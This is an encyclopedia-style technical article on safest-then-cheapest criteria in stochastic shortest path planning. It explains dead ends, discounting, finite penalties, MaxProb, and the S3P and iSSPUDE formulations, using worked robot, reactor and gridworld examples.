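# Safest-then-cheapest criteria in stochastic shortest path planning

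## Planning toward a goal that may become unreachable: the problem before 2012

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with deciding in advance what actions to take. Much of it deals with agents that have to reach a goal, such as a robot delivering a package, when actions do not always have the intended effect. If some mistakes are irreversible, there may be no plan that is certain to succeed. The planner then needs a rule for choosing among plans that differ in how often they fail and how much they cost. A safest-then-cheapest criterion is one such rule. It selects the plan with the lowest expected cost from among those with the highest probability of reaching the goal.

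Researchers in probabilistic planning formalized the safest-then-cheapest rule in 2012 because the standard model at the time did not work when some risk of failure was unavoidable.

### The stochastic shortest path problem

That model builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, known probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a cost for each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state. A stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) is an MDP with goal states, where the aim is to reach a goal at the least expected total cost. Once the agent reaches a goal, it stays there and incurs no further cost.

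Suppose a robot stands at a depot and has to reach a clinic. It can try a path across a field, which costs 1. Half the time the path takes it to the clinic, and half the time it finds the gate shut and ends up back at the depot. Or it can take the road, which costs 3 and always gets there. Write J(s) for the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state s. At the clinic J is 0, and at the depot

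J(depot) = min { 1 + ½ · 0 + ½ · J(depot), 3 }.

If the robot always takes the field path, its expected cost x satisfies x = 1 + ½x, so x = 2. That is less than 3, and the best policy is to keep trying the field. The line above is an instance of the Bellman equation, which for any state s other than a goal reads

J(s) = min over actions a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ].

Here C(s, a) is the cost of the action, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

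Value iteration is the usual way to solve the equation. It starts with any guess for J, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. From a guess of 0 for the depot, the values run 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on up to 2. From a guess of 10, they run 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on down to 2. In an SSP the equation has exactly one solution, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess.

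*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives two assumptions that guarantee this. First, there must be a proper policy, meaning one that reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. Second, every improper policy must have infinite expected cost from each state where it is not certain to reach the goal. Without the second assumption, the policy with the lowest expected cost may never reach the goal. If the robot could also wait at the depot at zero cost, waiting forever would cost 0, less than the 2 it takes to do the job, so the "optimal" robot would never leave. The second assumption is hard to check directly, so most solvers instead require every action outside the goal to have a positive cost.

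### Dead ends and infinite cost

A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. For example, there might be a ditch beside the field path that the robot can never get out of, where it spins its wheels at a cost of 1 per step. The Bellman equation for the ditch is J(ditch) = 1 + J(ditch), which no finite number satisfies. Value iteration starting from 0 gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, without converging.

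If the road is still perfectly safe, the dead end is avoidable and causes little trouble. The field path has infinite expected cost, so the ordinary SSP criterion chooses the road, whether the road costs 3 or 3 million. The criterion therefore already puts safety ahead of any finite cost, provided that some policy is completely safe. Value iteration over the whole state space still fails, because that space includes the ditch, but Kolobov, Mausam and Weld point out that heuristic search works. It searches outward from a known start and examines only states that look promising, so it stops considering the ditch as the ditch's cost grows.

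A dead end is unavoidable if every policy risks entering one. Let the field path now lead to the clinic with probability 0.9 and into the ditch with probability 0.1, and let the road, slippery after rain, lead to the clinic with probability 0.99 and into the ditch with probability 0.01. The costs of setting out are still 1 and 3. After the robot has had time for n steps in the ditch, the expected cost so far is

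- 1 + 0.1n for the field path,
- 3 + 0.01n for the road.

If every policy in a problem has some probability of never reaching the goal, and every step outside the goal costs at least c > 0, then every policy has infinite expected cost. For a policy that fails with probability q > 0, the failing runs alone contribute at least q · n · c to the expected cost after n steps, and this grows without limit as n increases, however small q is. Expected cost therefore cannot distinguish a policy that fails once in a hundred runs from one that fails every time.

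Stopping the count after a fixed number of steps does not help much, because the choice of cut-off determines which path looks better. At n = 10 the field path looks better, with a count of 2 against 3.1 for the road, but at n = 100 the road looks better, with 4 against 11. The order flips at about 22 steps.

*Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) lists limited budgets or resources, and actions that can fail until the options run out, as common sources of unavoidable dead ends.

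### Discounting and finite penalties

By 2011 planners had several ways around the difficulty. One was discounting, which multiplies the cost of each later step by a further factor γ between 0 and 1, so that an endless series of costs has a finite sum. Staying in the ditch forever, at 1 per step, then costs 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 that comes to 20, and the field path costs 2.9 against 3.19 for the road. With γ = 0.99 the ditch costs 100, and the field path costs 10.9 against 3.99 for the road. How much risk the robot takes therefore depends on the discount factor, which has no obvious meaning in a delivery problem.

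Robotics researchers had met this problem some years before. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied robots near staircases and steep slopes, where reaching the goal is often the primary aim and travel time is secondary. They had begun the comparison in Koenig and Liu (2000), *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*. They showed that if each action carries a penalty and there is no discounting, the plan with the best expected reward also reaches the goal, provided that some plan can. With discounting, this guarantee disappears, and the best-scoring plan may lead the robot into a trap that it could have avoided. In their explanation, discounting amounts to modelling an agent that is optimistic in the face of uncertainty. The 2002 paper also gives a method that prevents the trapping by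 deleting selected states before planning. Because the undiscounted result assumes that success is attainable, however, it does not rank policies that all carry some risk.

Choosing a discount factor γ close enough to 1 sometimes solves the problem. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) found that on two standard test problems with unavoidable dead ends, a high enough discount factor yielded the safest policies, and the cheapest among them. The threshold was 0.95 on one problem and 0.3 on the other, and there was no way to know it beforehand. The method worked because every dead end in those problems had the same running cost. On a specially built grid, where the cost of being stuck depended on the route taken, even factors above 0.99 did not yield the highest success probability. The same can happen with the robot if being stuck costs 20 per step beside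 the road but only 1 beside the field. Because failing there costs less, the field path has the lower discounted cost at every value of γ, even though it fails ten times as often.

A finite penalty is more direct. The planner charges a fixed cost D for failing, and the run ends there. The robot's two options then cost 1 + 0.1D and 3 + 0.01D, and the road has the lower cost once D exceeds about 22. This is reasonable for many problems. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld give the example of someone who must fly to another city for a concert and can take a cheap connection or hire a jet. Missing the concert wastes the price of a ticket, so D is that price. Similarly, in a driving problem from the 2004 planning competition, which TU Dortmund's *Tireworld* describes, ordinary actions cost 1 and calling roadside assistance costs 100.

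If the penalty D applies only at dead ends, a state with some chance of reaching the goal can have a higher expected cost than a state with none. Suppose a state's only action costs ε(D + 1) and leads to the goal with a tiny probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The state's expected cost is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D, or D + ε, while a dead end costs D. A larger D does not fix this, because the difference is always ε. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld therefore let the agent incur the penalty D and give up in any state, which caps every state's expected cost at D. The miniGPT planning software already worked this way in effect.

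The penalty D still has to be chosen. In some settings nobody can justify a particular value, yet the success rate can depend heavily on it. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld illustrate this with a three-state problem in which one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and another costs 3 and always reaches it. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner that minimizes expected cost may return either one. A large enough penalty would make the planner choose the safest policy (the 2012 work on infinite penalties examined how large it must be), but the goal probability would still enter the calculation only through the chosen penalty.

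### MaxProb and its false solutions

The remaining option was to ignore cost and maximize goal probability, the probability that a policy ever reaches the goal. This criterion is called MaxProb, a name that comes from *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2011). The paper's example is shutting down a nuclear reactor, where the cost of moving a control rod is hard to estimate and the penalty for a failed shutdown is even harder, but MaxProb requires neither. In the robot example, MaxProb selects the road because it has a goal probability of 0.99, compared with 0.9 for the alternative.

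MaxProb's weakness is that it ignores cost. If a helicopter that costs 500 also delivers with probability 0.99, the helicopter and the road are equally good under MaxProb.

There is a less visible problem in the mathematics. Write P*(s) for the highest goal probability that any policy achieves from s. It satisfies

P*(s) = 1 if s is a goal,

P*(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) P*(s′) otherwise.

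This is the Bellman equation with the costs removed and a maximum in place of the minimum. But the costs were what guaranteed a single solution. Reduce the reactor to two states, "rods in" and "rods out", with free actions that move between them. Suppose that with the rods in, the operator can also attempt the shutdown, which succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise ruins the reactor for good. The equations are

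P(out) = P(in),

P(in) = max { 0.6, P(out) }.

The true value is 0.6 for both states, but the equations also hold if both values are 0.8 or 1. Each state's inflated value is supported only by the other's, and no action has to reach the goal with that probability. In an SSP, each pass around the loop would add a positive cost, which would rule out these false solutions. Without the shutdown option, both states are dead ends with a true value of 0, but giving both any value from 0 to 1 satisfies the equations.

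A planner can know the correct values and still act badly. Raising the rods and lowering them again has the same value, 0.6, as attempting the shutdown now, so a planner that breaks the tie badly will move the rods up and down forever and succeed with probability 0. Teichteil-Königsbuch gives a smaller example of the same problem, in which the highest probability of reaching the goal from the initial state is 0.95 and one action just returns the agent to that state. Taking this action once leaves the highest probability at 0.95, but a policy that always takes it never reaches the goal.

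A simple way to get the correct values is to start value iteration at 0 for every state except the goal. Steinmetz and colleagues note that the values are guaranteed to converge to the right answer when they start low, but not when they start high. The efficient methods, however, start high. Heuristic search saves time and memory by assuming that each unexamined state has the best possible value, then ignoring states that look poor even under that assumption. A planner that starts from 0 has to evaluate every state it could reach.

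Kolobov and colleagues proposed a repair, FRET (Find, Revise, Eliminate Traps). The algorithm runs a heuristic search until the values stop changing. It then builds a graph of all the actions that look best under those values and looks for traps, which are groups of states, linked to one another, that contain no goal and that none of those actions leaves. If no action at all leads out of a trap, its states are dead ends and get a dead end's value. Otherwise the algorithm resets the whole group to the value of its best exit. Then the search resumes. In the reactor example, both states start at 1 and the search leaves them there. The graph shows a closed loop between them, and the best exit is the shutdown attempt at 0.6, so both states drop to 0.6. To obtain a policy, the algorithm works backward from the goal, giving each state an action that has some chance of leading to a state it has already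 handled, so that the policy can't circle forever.

On 15 problems from the 2008 planning competition, with 2 GB of memory, FRET solved the first six and value iteration solved the first four. FRET also finished the sixth problem sooner than value iteration finished the fourth. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. As Steinmetz and colleagues later objected, the test covered one kind of problem, and only FRET used a program that recognizes dead ends early, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the search itself.

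### What the competitions measured

The test problems came from the International Planning Competition, which added a probabilistic track in 2004. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes the rules. Each planner connected to a server that simulated the world, and had 15 minutes to run each problem 30 times. On "goal problems" the score was the percentage of successful runs. On "reward problems" it was the reward for reaching the goal minus the cost of the actions, averaged over all 30 runs, including failures. In one block-stacking problem, the goal was worth 500 and picking up a block cost 1. A failed run lost the 500, so this scoring was another form of finite penalty.

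In Exploding Blocksworld, one of the 2004 problems, each block has a 0.3 chance of exploding whenever the planner puts it down, until it has exploded once. The explosion destroys whatever is directly beneath the block. The standard trick of first spreading all the blocks on the table will therefore probably destroy the table. With seven blocks, the probability is 92%. Even the best policy on the competition's instance has to take two such risks, so it succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

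In 2006 the organizers ranked planners by successful runs. *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (Bonet and Givan, 2006) reports that the winner completed 2,199 of 4,050 runs, about 54%, and also gives average times and numbers of steps. For 2008, *6th International Planning Competition* (Bryce and Buffet, 2008) defined a valid solution as a proper policy but, not quite consistently, also announced a large reward for each success and a large cost for each failure. Some of that year's Exploding Blocksworld problems had no proper policy. According to Kolobov and colleagues, the winner on that set was the planner with the highest share of successes in 100 trials, so the ranking criterion was MaxProb in practice.

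Teichteil-Königsbuch wrote in 2012 that past competitions had "partly ranked" planners on two measures together, the probability of reaching the goal and the average cost of the runs that reach it, and that no existing method optimized the pair. "Partly" seems right, because success rate dominated in 2006 and the 2004 reward score mixed the cost of failed runs with that of successful ones. Steinmetz and colleagues add that the time limit favored policies that reach the goal quickly. Still, people who compared planners clearly cared about both success and cost, while the planners optimized either one alone or a weighted sum with an arbitrary weight.

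### Strict priority

Another way to combine two aims is to rank them. The Olympic medal table usually ranks countries by gold medals and uses silvers only to break ties. A country with one gold and no other medals therefore ranks above a country with forty silvers and no golds. This is called strict priority, or lexicographic priority, because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. With this method, nobody has to decide how many silvers are worth one gold.

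In the robot example, the rule discards the field path, which succeeds with probability 0.9 when 0.99 is available. The road and the helicopter both succeed with probability 0.99, so the rule compares their costs and chooses the road, which costs 3 rather than 500. The planner needs neither a discount factor nor a penalty for the ditch. However, cost matters only when the probabilities are exactly equal. If the helicopter succeeded with probability 0.9901, the rule would choose it whatever its cost.

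The rule still needs a definition of "lowest expected cost". Every policy tied at the maximum probability of reaching the goal, 0.99, has runs that end in the ditch and keep accumulating cost, so its expected cost is infinite unless the definition limits which runs, or which parts of runs, to count. The first proposal of 2012, S3P, counted only the runs that reach the goal.

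## Safest first, then cheapest among successful runs: S3P in 2012

Teichteil-Königsbuch, a researcher at the French aerospace laboratory Onera, named the new type of problem the stochastic safest and shortest path problem, or S3P. A solution is a policy with the lowest conditional cost among all MaxProb policies. Conditional cost is the expected cost over only the runs that reach the goal. In the robot example, every successful trip by road costs 3, so the road's conditional cost is 3, no matter how long the robot spins its wheels on the one trip in a hundred that fails.

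### Goal probability and conditional cost

The definition uses two functions, which the 2012 paper calls the goal-probability and goal-cost functions. For a given policy π, Pₙ(s) is the probability of reaching the goal from state s in at most n steps, and Kₙ(s) is the average cost of the runs that do so. As n grows, they approach the policy's overall goal probability P(s) and its conditional cost K(s).

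A policy is optimal for an S3P if it meets two conditions:

- From every state, its goal probability equals the maximum, P*(s).
- From every state, its conditional cost is no higher than that of any other policy that meets the first condition.

The comparison covers only stationary deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. This restriction matters when some costs are negative.

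Both functions can be computed one step at a time. The goal probability follows the usual pattern:

Pₙ(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) Pₙ₋₁(s′),

starting from P₀ = 1 at goals and 0 everywhere else. The conditional cost follows a less familiar one:

Kₙ(s) = (1 / Pₙ(s)) · Σ T(s, π(s), s′) Pₙ₋₁(s′) [ C(s, π(s), s′) + Kₙ₋₁(s′) ],

starting from K₀ = 0. Here the cost C may also depend on the outcome s′. The formula applies where Pₙ(s) is positive, and K is 0 by convention where the policy cannot reach the goal.

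An ordinary expected cost weights each next state s′ by T, the probability of moving there. This formula also multiplies by the chance of success from s′, then divides by the chance of success from s. The result is the probability that the run moved to s′, given that it eventually reached the goal. A next state with no chance of success gets a weight of 0, so what happens there doesn't affect K. The division makes the weights add to 1, because the sum of T(s, π(s), s′) Pₙ₋₁(s′) over all next states is Pₙ(s).

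If a policy is certain to succeed, the goal probabilities along its route are all 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary one. So when some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, Teichteil-Königsbuch's criterion gives the same solution as the standard SSP criterion, provided the standard one is well defined.

### An example with four policies

The paper illustrates the criterion with an initial state I, a goal G, an intermediate state s and a dead end d. The only action in s costs 1 and leads to G or d with equal probability. Staying in d costs nothing. There are four actions to choose from in I, which gives four policies:

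| Action in I | Cost | Leads to | Goal probability | Expected cost over all runs | Conditional cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | G (0.9) or s (0.1) | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2 | G (0.9) or s (0.1) | 0.95 | 2.1 | 2.05 |
| 3 | −1 | d (0.9) or s (0.1) | 0.05 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Loop | positive | I | 0 | infinite | none |

Policies 1 and 2 reach the goal directly with probability 0.9 and through s with probability 0.1 × 0.5, for a total of 0.95. Policy 3 can reach it only through s, so its probability is 0.05. Yet policy 3 has the lowest expected cost, −0.9, because action 3 has a cost of −1 and being stuck has a cost of 0. A planner that minimizes expected cost would therefore choose policy 3, which fails 95% of the time.

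Under S3P, only policies 1 and 2 remain after the first stage. A successful run of policy 1 costs 1 if it goes directly and 2 if it passes through s, so the conditional cost is

(0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.95 = 1 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05.

For policy 2 it is

(0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 3) / 0.95 = 1.95 / 0.95 ≈ 2.05.

The paper gives the second figure as 1.85, which is an arithmetic error. The only difference between the two policies is that the first action costs 1 more under policy 2 on every run, so the averages must differ by exactly 1. The error doesn't change the result that policy 1 is optimal.

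The step-by-step formula gives the same answer. Under policy 1, one in ten runs passes through s, but half of those fail, so only one in nineteen successful runs does. The formula therefore gives s a weight of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, instead of 0.1.

If staying in d cost 1 per step instead of 0, every policy would have infinite expected cost, but the conditional costs would not change because no successful run enters d.

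The same feature explains why policy 1 has a conditional cost of 1.05 but an expected cost of 1.1 in the original version. One run in twenty passes through s and then fails, at a cost of 2, and the conditional cost leaves those runs out. It is debatable whether failed runs should cost nothing, and MCMP, a rival criterion from 2017, treats them differently.

### Why safety has to come first

Policy 3 also has the lowest conditional cost in the table. Its one route to the goal costs −1 + 1 = 0, compared with 1.05 for policy 1. Minimizing conditional cost alone would therefore select the same bad policy as minimizing expected cost.

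This can happen even without negative costs. Suppose half of a robot's trips reach a certain junction at a cost of 1 and the other half at a cost of 10, and the rest of the way adds no cost. If the robot always finishes the trip, its conditional cost is 5.5. If it drives into a ditch whenever the trip has already cost 10, the average includes only the trips that cost 1, so the conditional cost falls to 1. S3P rejects the second policy because it reaches the goal with probability 0.5, while the first reaches it with probability 1.

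The junction example also shows that a policy with the lowest conditional cost may need memory, since the robot's choice depends on the cost it has already accumulated. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of problem in general in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, though they maximized a reward instead of minimizing a cost and did not fix the goal probability first. Their example starts with a coin flip between two branches. On one branch, the agent collects a reward r and reaches the goal. On the other, it can go straight to the goal for no reward or gamble. Each gamble has a 1/2 chance of earning 1 and returning the agent to the same choice, and a 1/2 chance of ending in failure.

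An agent that gambles n times before going to the goal has a conditional expected reward of

r + (n − r) / (2ⁿ + 1),

which is highest at n = r + 2. So the best policy has to count its gambles, which no stationary policy can do. Stranger still, the right number of gambles depends on r, a reward on the other branch, which the agent can no longer reach. It matters because all successful runs go into one average, and a gamble is worthwhile only if it raises that average.

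Baier and colleagues proved that deciding whether the highest achievable conditional reward exceeds a given threshold is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient algorithm almost certainly does not exist. Their method for finding an optimal policy takes exponential time.

Putting goal probability first removes the difficulty in their example. Each gamble halves the chance of success, so the only MaxProb policy goes to the goal at once, with nothing left to count. More generally, conditional cost is the sum of probability times cost over the successful runs, divided by the goal probability. If two policies tie on goal probability, the one with the smaller sum has the lower conditional cost. A planner can minimize that sum one state at a time without knowing what happens on other branches.

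### Why the values stay finite

Teichteil-Königsbuch proved that both of his functions converge to finite values for any stationary policy, whether or not the policy is certain to reach the goal and whatever the signs of the costs.

The probability of reaching the goal converges because allowing more steps can never lower it, and it can't exceed 1.

For conditional cost, only the states from which the policy has some chance of success matter. Because there are finitely many of them, there are a number of steps N and a probability δ > 0 such that the policy reaches the goal within N steps with probability at least δ from any of these states. The probability that a run is still among them after k · N steps is then at most (1 − δ)ᵏ. A run's cost grows at most in proportion to its length, while the probability of a long run shrinks geometrically, so the conditional cost is finite. A run that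 leaves these states without reaching the goal has no further chance of success, so it never returns and does not enter the average.

The paper states this in terms of matrices. When the transition matrix is restricted to states with some chance of success, all its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. Each update therefore shrinks any error in the values, and they converge to a single answer. A similar result was already known for proper policies, where it covers every non-goal state, but here it is needed only for states that can contribute a successful run.

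### What holds for any costs

An S3P has finitely many states and actions, so it has finitely many stationary policies, each with a finite conditional cost. Teichteil-Königsbuch concludes that every S3P has an optimal stationary policy, even if the problem contains loops with negative total cost, which make the standard criterion useless.

This is correct for a single starting state, because a finite list of finite numbers always has a smallest member. But the definition requires one policy that is best from every state, and a loop with negative total cost can make that impossible. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and from either one the agent can move to the other at a cost of −1 or go to the goal at a cost of 1. Starting from A, the cheapest stationary policy moves to B and then to the goal, for a total cost of 0. Starting from B, the cheapest one moves to A and then to the goal,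 also for 0. No stationary policy can do both, because an agent that always moves from A to B and from B to A never reaches the goal.

In this example, an agent with a memory could circle any number of times before leaving, and each circuit would lower its cost by 2, so no policy would have the lowest cost. The finite optimum exists only because a stationary policy's choices cannot depend on how many circuits the agent has completed. The claim that S3P can handle negative loops is therefore weaker than it appears.

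Even when an optimal policy exists, it can be hard to find. A planner could in principle evaluate every stationary policy, but a problem with just 20 states and 5 actions in each has about 95 trillion of them.

### The trap action

A planner cannot simply compute the maximum probabilities P*, discard every action that does not achieve them, and then minimize cost over the rest. In the four-policy example, this would keep the loop along with actions 1 and 2.

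The test is misleading because it evaluates an action assuming the agent will behave optimally afterward. A stationary policy that takes the loop cannot behave optimally afterward, because it must take the loop every time the agent is in I.

Teichteil-Königsbuch's solution was to let the costs do the work. If every step outside the goal has a strictly positive cost, going around a loop is never free, and the second stage of the calculation eliminates loops that the first stage let through. His algorithm, GPCI (Goal-Probability and -Cost Iteration), works as follows:

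1. Compute P* by value iteration, starting from 1 at goals and 0 everywhere else.
2. In each state with a positive P*, keep only the actions for which Σ T(s, a, s′) P*(s′) equals P*(s). Set the cost of all dead ends to 0.
3. Starting from K₀ = 0, repeat the following update until the values settle, taking the minimum over the actions kept in step 2:

Kₙ(s) = min over a of (1 / P*(s)) · Σ T(s, a, s′) P*(s′) [ C(s, a, s′) + Kₙ₋₁(s′) ].

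4. In each state, choose an action that attains the minimum.

In the example, step 2 removes action 3 and keeps actions 1 and 2 and the loop. Suppose the loop costs 0.01. The estimate for I starts at 0, so the loop has the lowest value at first. Each round adds another circuit of the loop, which raises the estimate to 0.01, then 0.02, and so on. In round 106 the loop would bring the total to 1.06, which is more than the 1.05 that action 1 costs. From then on action 1 has the lowest value, and the algorithm selects it.

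If the loop were free, the estimate for I would stay at 0 forever and the resulting policy would never leave I. If it had a negative cost, the estimates would fall without limit. This is why the guarantee requires strictly positive costs. (The example itself does not meet that requirement, since action 3 costs −1 and staying in d is free, but step 2 disposes of action 3 and sets the cost of d to 0.)

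The same reasoning applies to larger traps. A policy that uses only the actions kept in step 2 can fall short of the maximum probability only by moving forever among states from which the goal is still reachable. The update in step 3 keeps adding the cost of these moves as though the policy would eventually reach the goal, so the policy's estimated cost grows without limit.

The paper states the theorem for positive costs but omits the proof, which its author describes as complex and too long to include. Kolobov and colleagues sketched a proof for the same update in their 2012 paper, where the update arises from an equivalent model with an infinite penalty for dead ends.

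According to Teichteil-Königsbuch, the running time of GPCI is polynomial in the number of states and actions, as it is for the standard Bellman equations. That is true of each round, but the number of rounds also depends on the probabilities and costs. With a loop that costs 0.01, a four-state problem takes over a hundred rounds, and with a loop that costs 0.0001 it would take over ten thousand. Step 2 also tests for exact equality between numbers that value iteration usually only approximates, so a program needs a tolerance within which two probabilities count as tied.

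### Testing GPCI against cost-minimizing planners

Teichteil-Königsbuch tested whether planners that minimize ordinary expected cost would find S3P-optimal policies anyway. He ran three algorithms besides GPCI, evaluated their policies with his own formulas for goal probability and conditional cost, and compared the results with GPCI's. Two of the three, value iteration and the popular heuristic search algorithm LRTDP, find policies with the lowest expected cost.

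The third, RFF, is a fast planner designed for a high success rate and low cost, though it guarantees neither. Teichteil-Königsbuch had developed it with Guillaume Infantès and Ugur Kuter, and the International Planning Competition's *Results* for 2008 list it as the winner of the track for probabilistic problems in which the current state is always known.

He tested the algorithms on six domains and gives results for one problem from each. He reports that the algorithms compared the same way on every other problem that all of them could solve. The largest problem had 247 states. Problems this small are enough to show whether two criteria lead to different policies, but they give little evidence of how GPCI would perform on problems of realistic size.

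In two of the domains, blocksworld and rectangle-tireworld, some policy succeeds with probability 1. GPCI, value iteration and LRTDP all found policies with a goal probability of 1 and the same cost, as the theory predicts. RFF was quick, but its policies cost far more than necessary.

The goal description in the rectangle-tireworld problem did not require the agent to be alive, a flaw that the International Planning Competition later acknowledged. A dead agent could use an action called "ghostTeleport" to go anywhere at low cost, so dying was a good way to reach the goal. If Teichteil-Königsbuch used the competition's file unchanged, the "safest" policy in this domain may have been one that killed the agent. That would not affect the comparison between algorithms, because all of them worked from the same goal description. However, a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the goal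 can still be unsafe if the goal definition doesn't exclude outcomes such as death.

### When discounting gives the same answer

A high enough discount factor yielded the safest and cheapest policies on two standard problems, triangle-tireworld and exploding blocksworld. With such a factor, value iteration and LRTDP matched GPCI on both problems, while RFF did not reach the maximum goal probability. In triangle-tireworld, that maximum was very slightly below 1.

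The agreement depends on every failed run having the same discounted cost. The simplest case is one in which every action costs 1. A run that fails then costs 1/(1 − γ), no matter what happens in it, and a run that reaches the goal after t steps costs (1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ). The expected discounted cost of a policy is therefore

(1 − E) / (1 − γ),

where E is the sum of probability times γᵗ over the successful runs. The policy with the lowest discounted cost is the one with the highest E. When γ is close to 1, γᵗ is roughly 1 − (1 − γ)t, so

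E ≈ goal probability − (1 − γ) × (sum of probability × length over the successful runs).

Once γ is close enough to 1, the second term is too small to outweigh any difference in goal probability, so it only separates policies that are tied. Among those, the policy whose successful runs are shortest on average ranks highest. With unit costs, this is the policy with the lowest conditional cost, so the ranking is the same as S3P's.

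This is also why nobody can know in advance how high the discount factor has to be. The second term must be smaller than the smallest gap in goal probability between the best policies and the next best, and finding that gap requires solving the problem first.

### When discounting gives a different answer

Teichteil-Königsbuch built a grid to show discounting going wrong. An agent moves from a start to a goal, and each action, including staying put, costs 1. One route passes through doors D1 and D2, and a more direct route passes through D3 and D4.

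In the first version, grid-I, doors close with probability 0.25 and never reopen. Every later move costs an extra 1 if D1 or D2 closes, and an extra 3 if D3 or D4 closes. S3P prefers the route through D3 and D4 because it is safer.

On this version, value iteration and LRTDP missed the maximum goal probability even with discount factors above 0.99. RFF did better than either but also fell short of GPCI. As with the robot whose ditches had different running costs, failure costs less on the riskier route. With one door closed, an endless run costs 2 per step on that route and 4 per step on the safer one. When γ is close to 1, the safer route therefore has to cut the probability of failure by more than half to have the lower expected discounted cost.

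In the second version, grid-II, the doors stay open, but each time the agent goes through one, there is a 0.25 chance that the goal disappears. The extra costs are unchanged. Both routes go through two doors, so both succeed with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, and the first stage of S3P ranks them equally. The second stage selects the route through D3 and D4, which costs less when the goal remains.

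All three of the other algorithms found policies with the maximum goal probability on grid-II, but at a much higher conditional cost than GPCI's policy. Value iteration and LRTDP preferred D1 and D2 because they counted the cost of failed runs, which is lower there. It is harder to call this wrong here, because someone who bears the cost of a robot wandering around after its goal has disappeared might well prefer D1 and D2. GPCI does better on grid-II by S3P's measure, which assumes that the cost of failed runs is irrelevant.

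The grid-I result is stronger evidence, since the other algorithms also succeeded less often there. But it counts against discounting, not against every single-number alternative. The experiments did not include a fixed penalty for failure. A large enough penalty would also have led to the safer route on grid-I, because it would be the same wherever the agent got stuck.

GPCI was also the fastest of the four algorithms on both grids, although it uses no heuristic and updates every state that the agent could reach. Teichteil-Königsbuch attributes this to GPCI not computing the cost of failed runs. The discount factor probably explains much of the gap. With γ = 0.99, value iteration starting from 0 needs about 460 rounds to get within 1% of the cost of an endless run, whereas GPCI sets the cost of a dead end to 0 and leaves it there. On larger problems, updating every reachable state would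 take up the most time, and his stated next step was to develop heuristic search for the two-stage criterion.

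## Failure as an infinite cost: iSSPUDE in 2012

In 2012, Kolobov and colleagues at the University of Washington arrived at nearly the same criterion as S3P, which they learned of only after submitting their paper. The paper already included heuristic search for the criterion. They started from the cost of failure, asking whether the planner can avoid dead ends altogether and, if it can't, whether ending up in one can be given a finite cost.

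### Three classes of problem

The possible answers give three classes of problem:

- SSPADE, an SSP with avoidable dead ends. The planner knows the starting state, and at least one policy is certain to reach the goal from there. The aim is still the lowest expected cost.
- fSSPUDE, an SSP with unavoidable dead ends and a finite penalty D for failing. The aim is the lowest expected cost, including the penalty.
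- iSSPUDE, the same kind of problem with an infinite penalty. The aim is the highest goal probability, then the lowest conditional cost.

The robot that can take either a field path beside a ditch or a perfectly safe road faces an SSPADE. Value iteration does not converge even when restricted to the states reachable from the depot, because the ditch is one of them. The planner would have to distinguish a cost that grows forever from one that converges slowly, and Kolobov and colleagues knew of no method for that.

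Heuristic search works better, but some versions need changes. In *Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs with Dead Ends*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld wrote that LRTDP works on these problems unmodified. The conference version corrected this. LRTDP learns from simulated runs, and a run that enters the ditch never ends. In his doctoral thesis, *Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Kolobov (2013) suggests cutting off each run after a fixed number of steps. To guarantee the right answer, this limit must be at least the number of states, which can make runs wastefully long in large problems.

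### When failure has a price

The concert trip illustrates fSSPUDE. Suppose the ticket is worth 300, an ordinary flight costs 200 and arrives in time with probability 0.7, and a private jet costs 5,000 and arrives in time with probability 0.99. The expected cost is 200 + 0.3 × 300 = 290 for the flight and 5,003 for the jet. Staying at home costs 300, the value of the wasted ticket, so the traveler should take the flight. If the ticket were worth only 250, the flight would have an expected cost of 275, and the traveler should stay at home and lose 250.

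Staying at home is what the cap on costs represents. The cap keeps a state with some hope of success from looking worse than a dead end, and it also solves a practical problem. The description of a planning problem lists the goals but not the dead ends, so a planner can't simply charge D on entering a dead end. It would first have to work out which states are dead ends. With the cap, the Bellman equation becomes

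J(s) = min { D, min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ] }.

The estimated cost of a dead end rises until it reaches D and then stops, whether or not the planner has identified the state as a dead end.

This is the same as giving every state an extra action that costs D and leads straight to the goal. With that action, the agent can always reach the goal from any state, so an fSSPUDE is an ordinary SSP, and the usual algorithms solve it with almost no change.

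### The Everest argument

Kolobov and colleagues illustrate iSSPUDE with the example of planning an ascent of Mount Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, and they argue that people can regard the price of their own lives as infinite. Every plan then has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't rank the plans. They propose maximizing the probability of reaching the goal, which they equate with minimizing the chance of a lethal accident, and then choosing the cheapest such plan.

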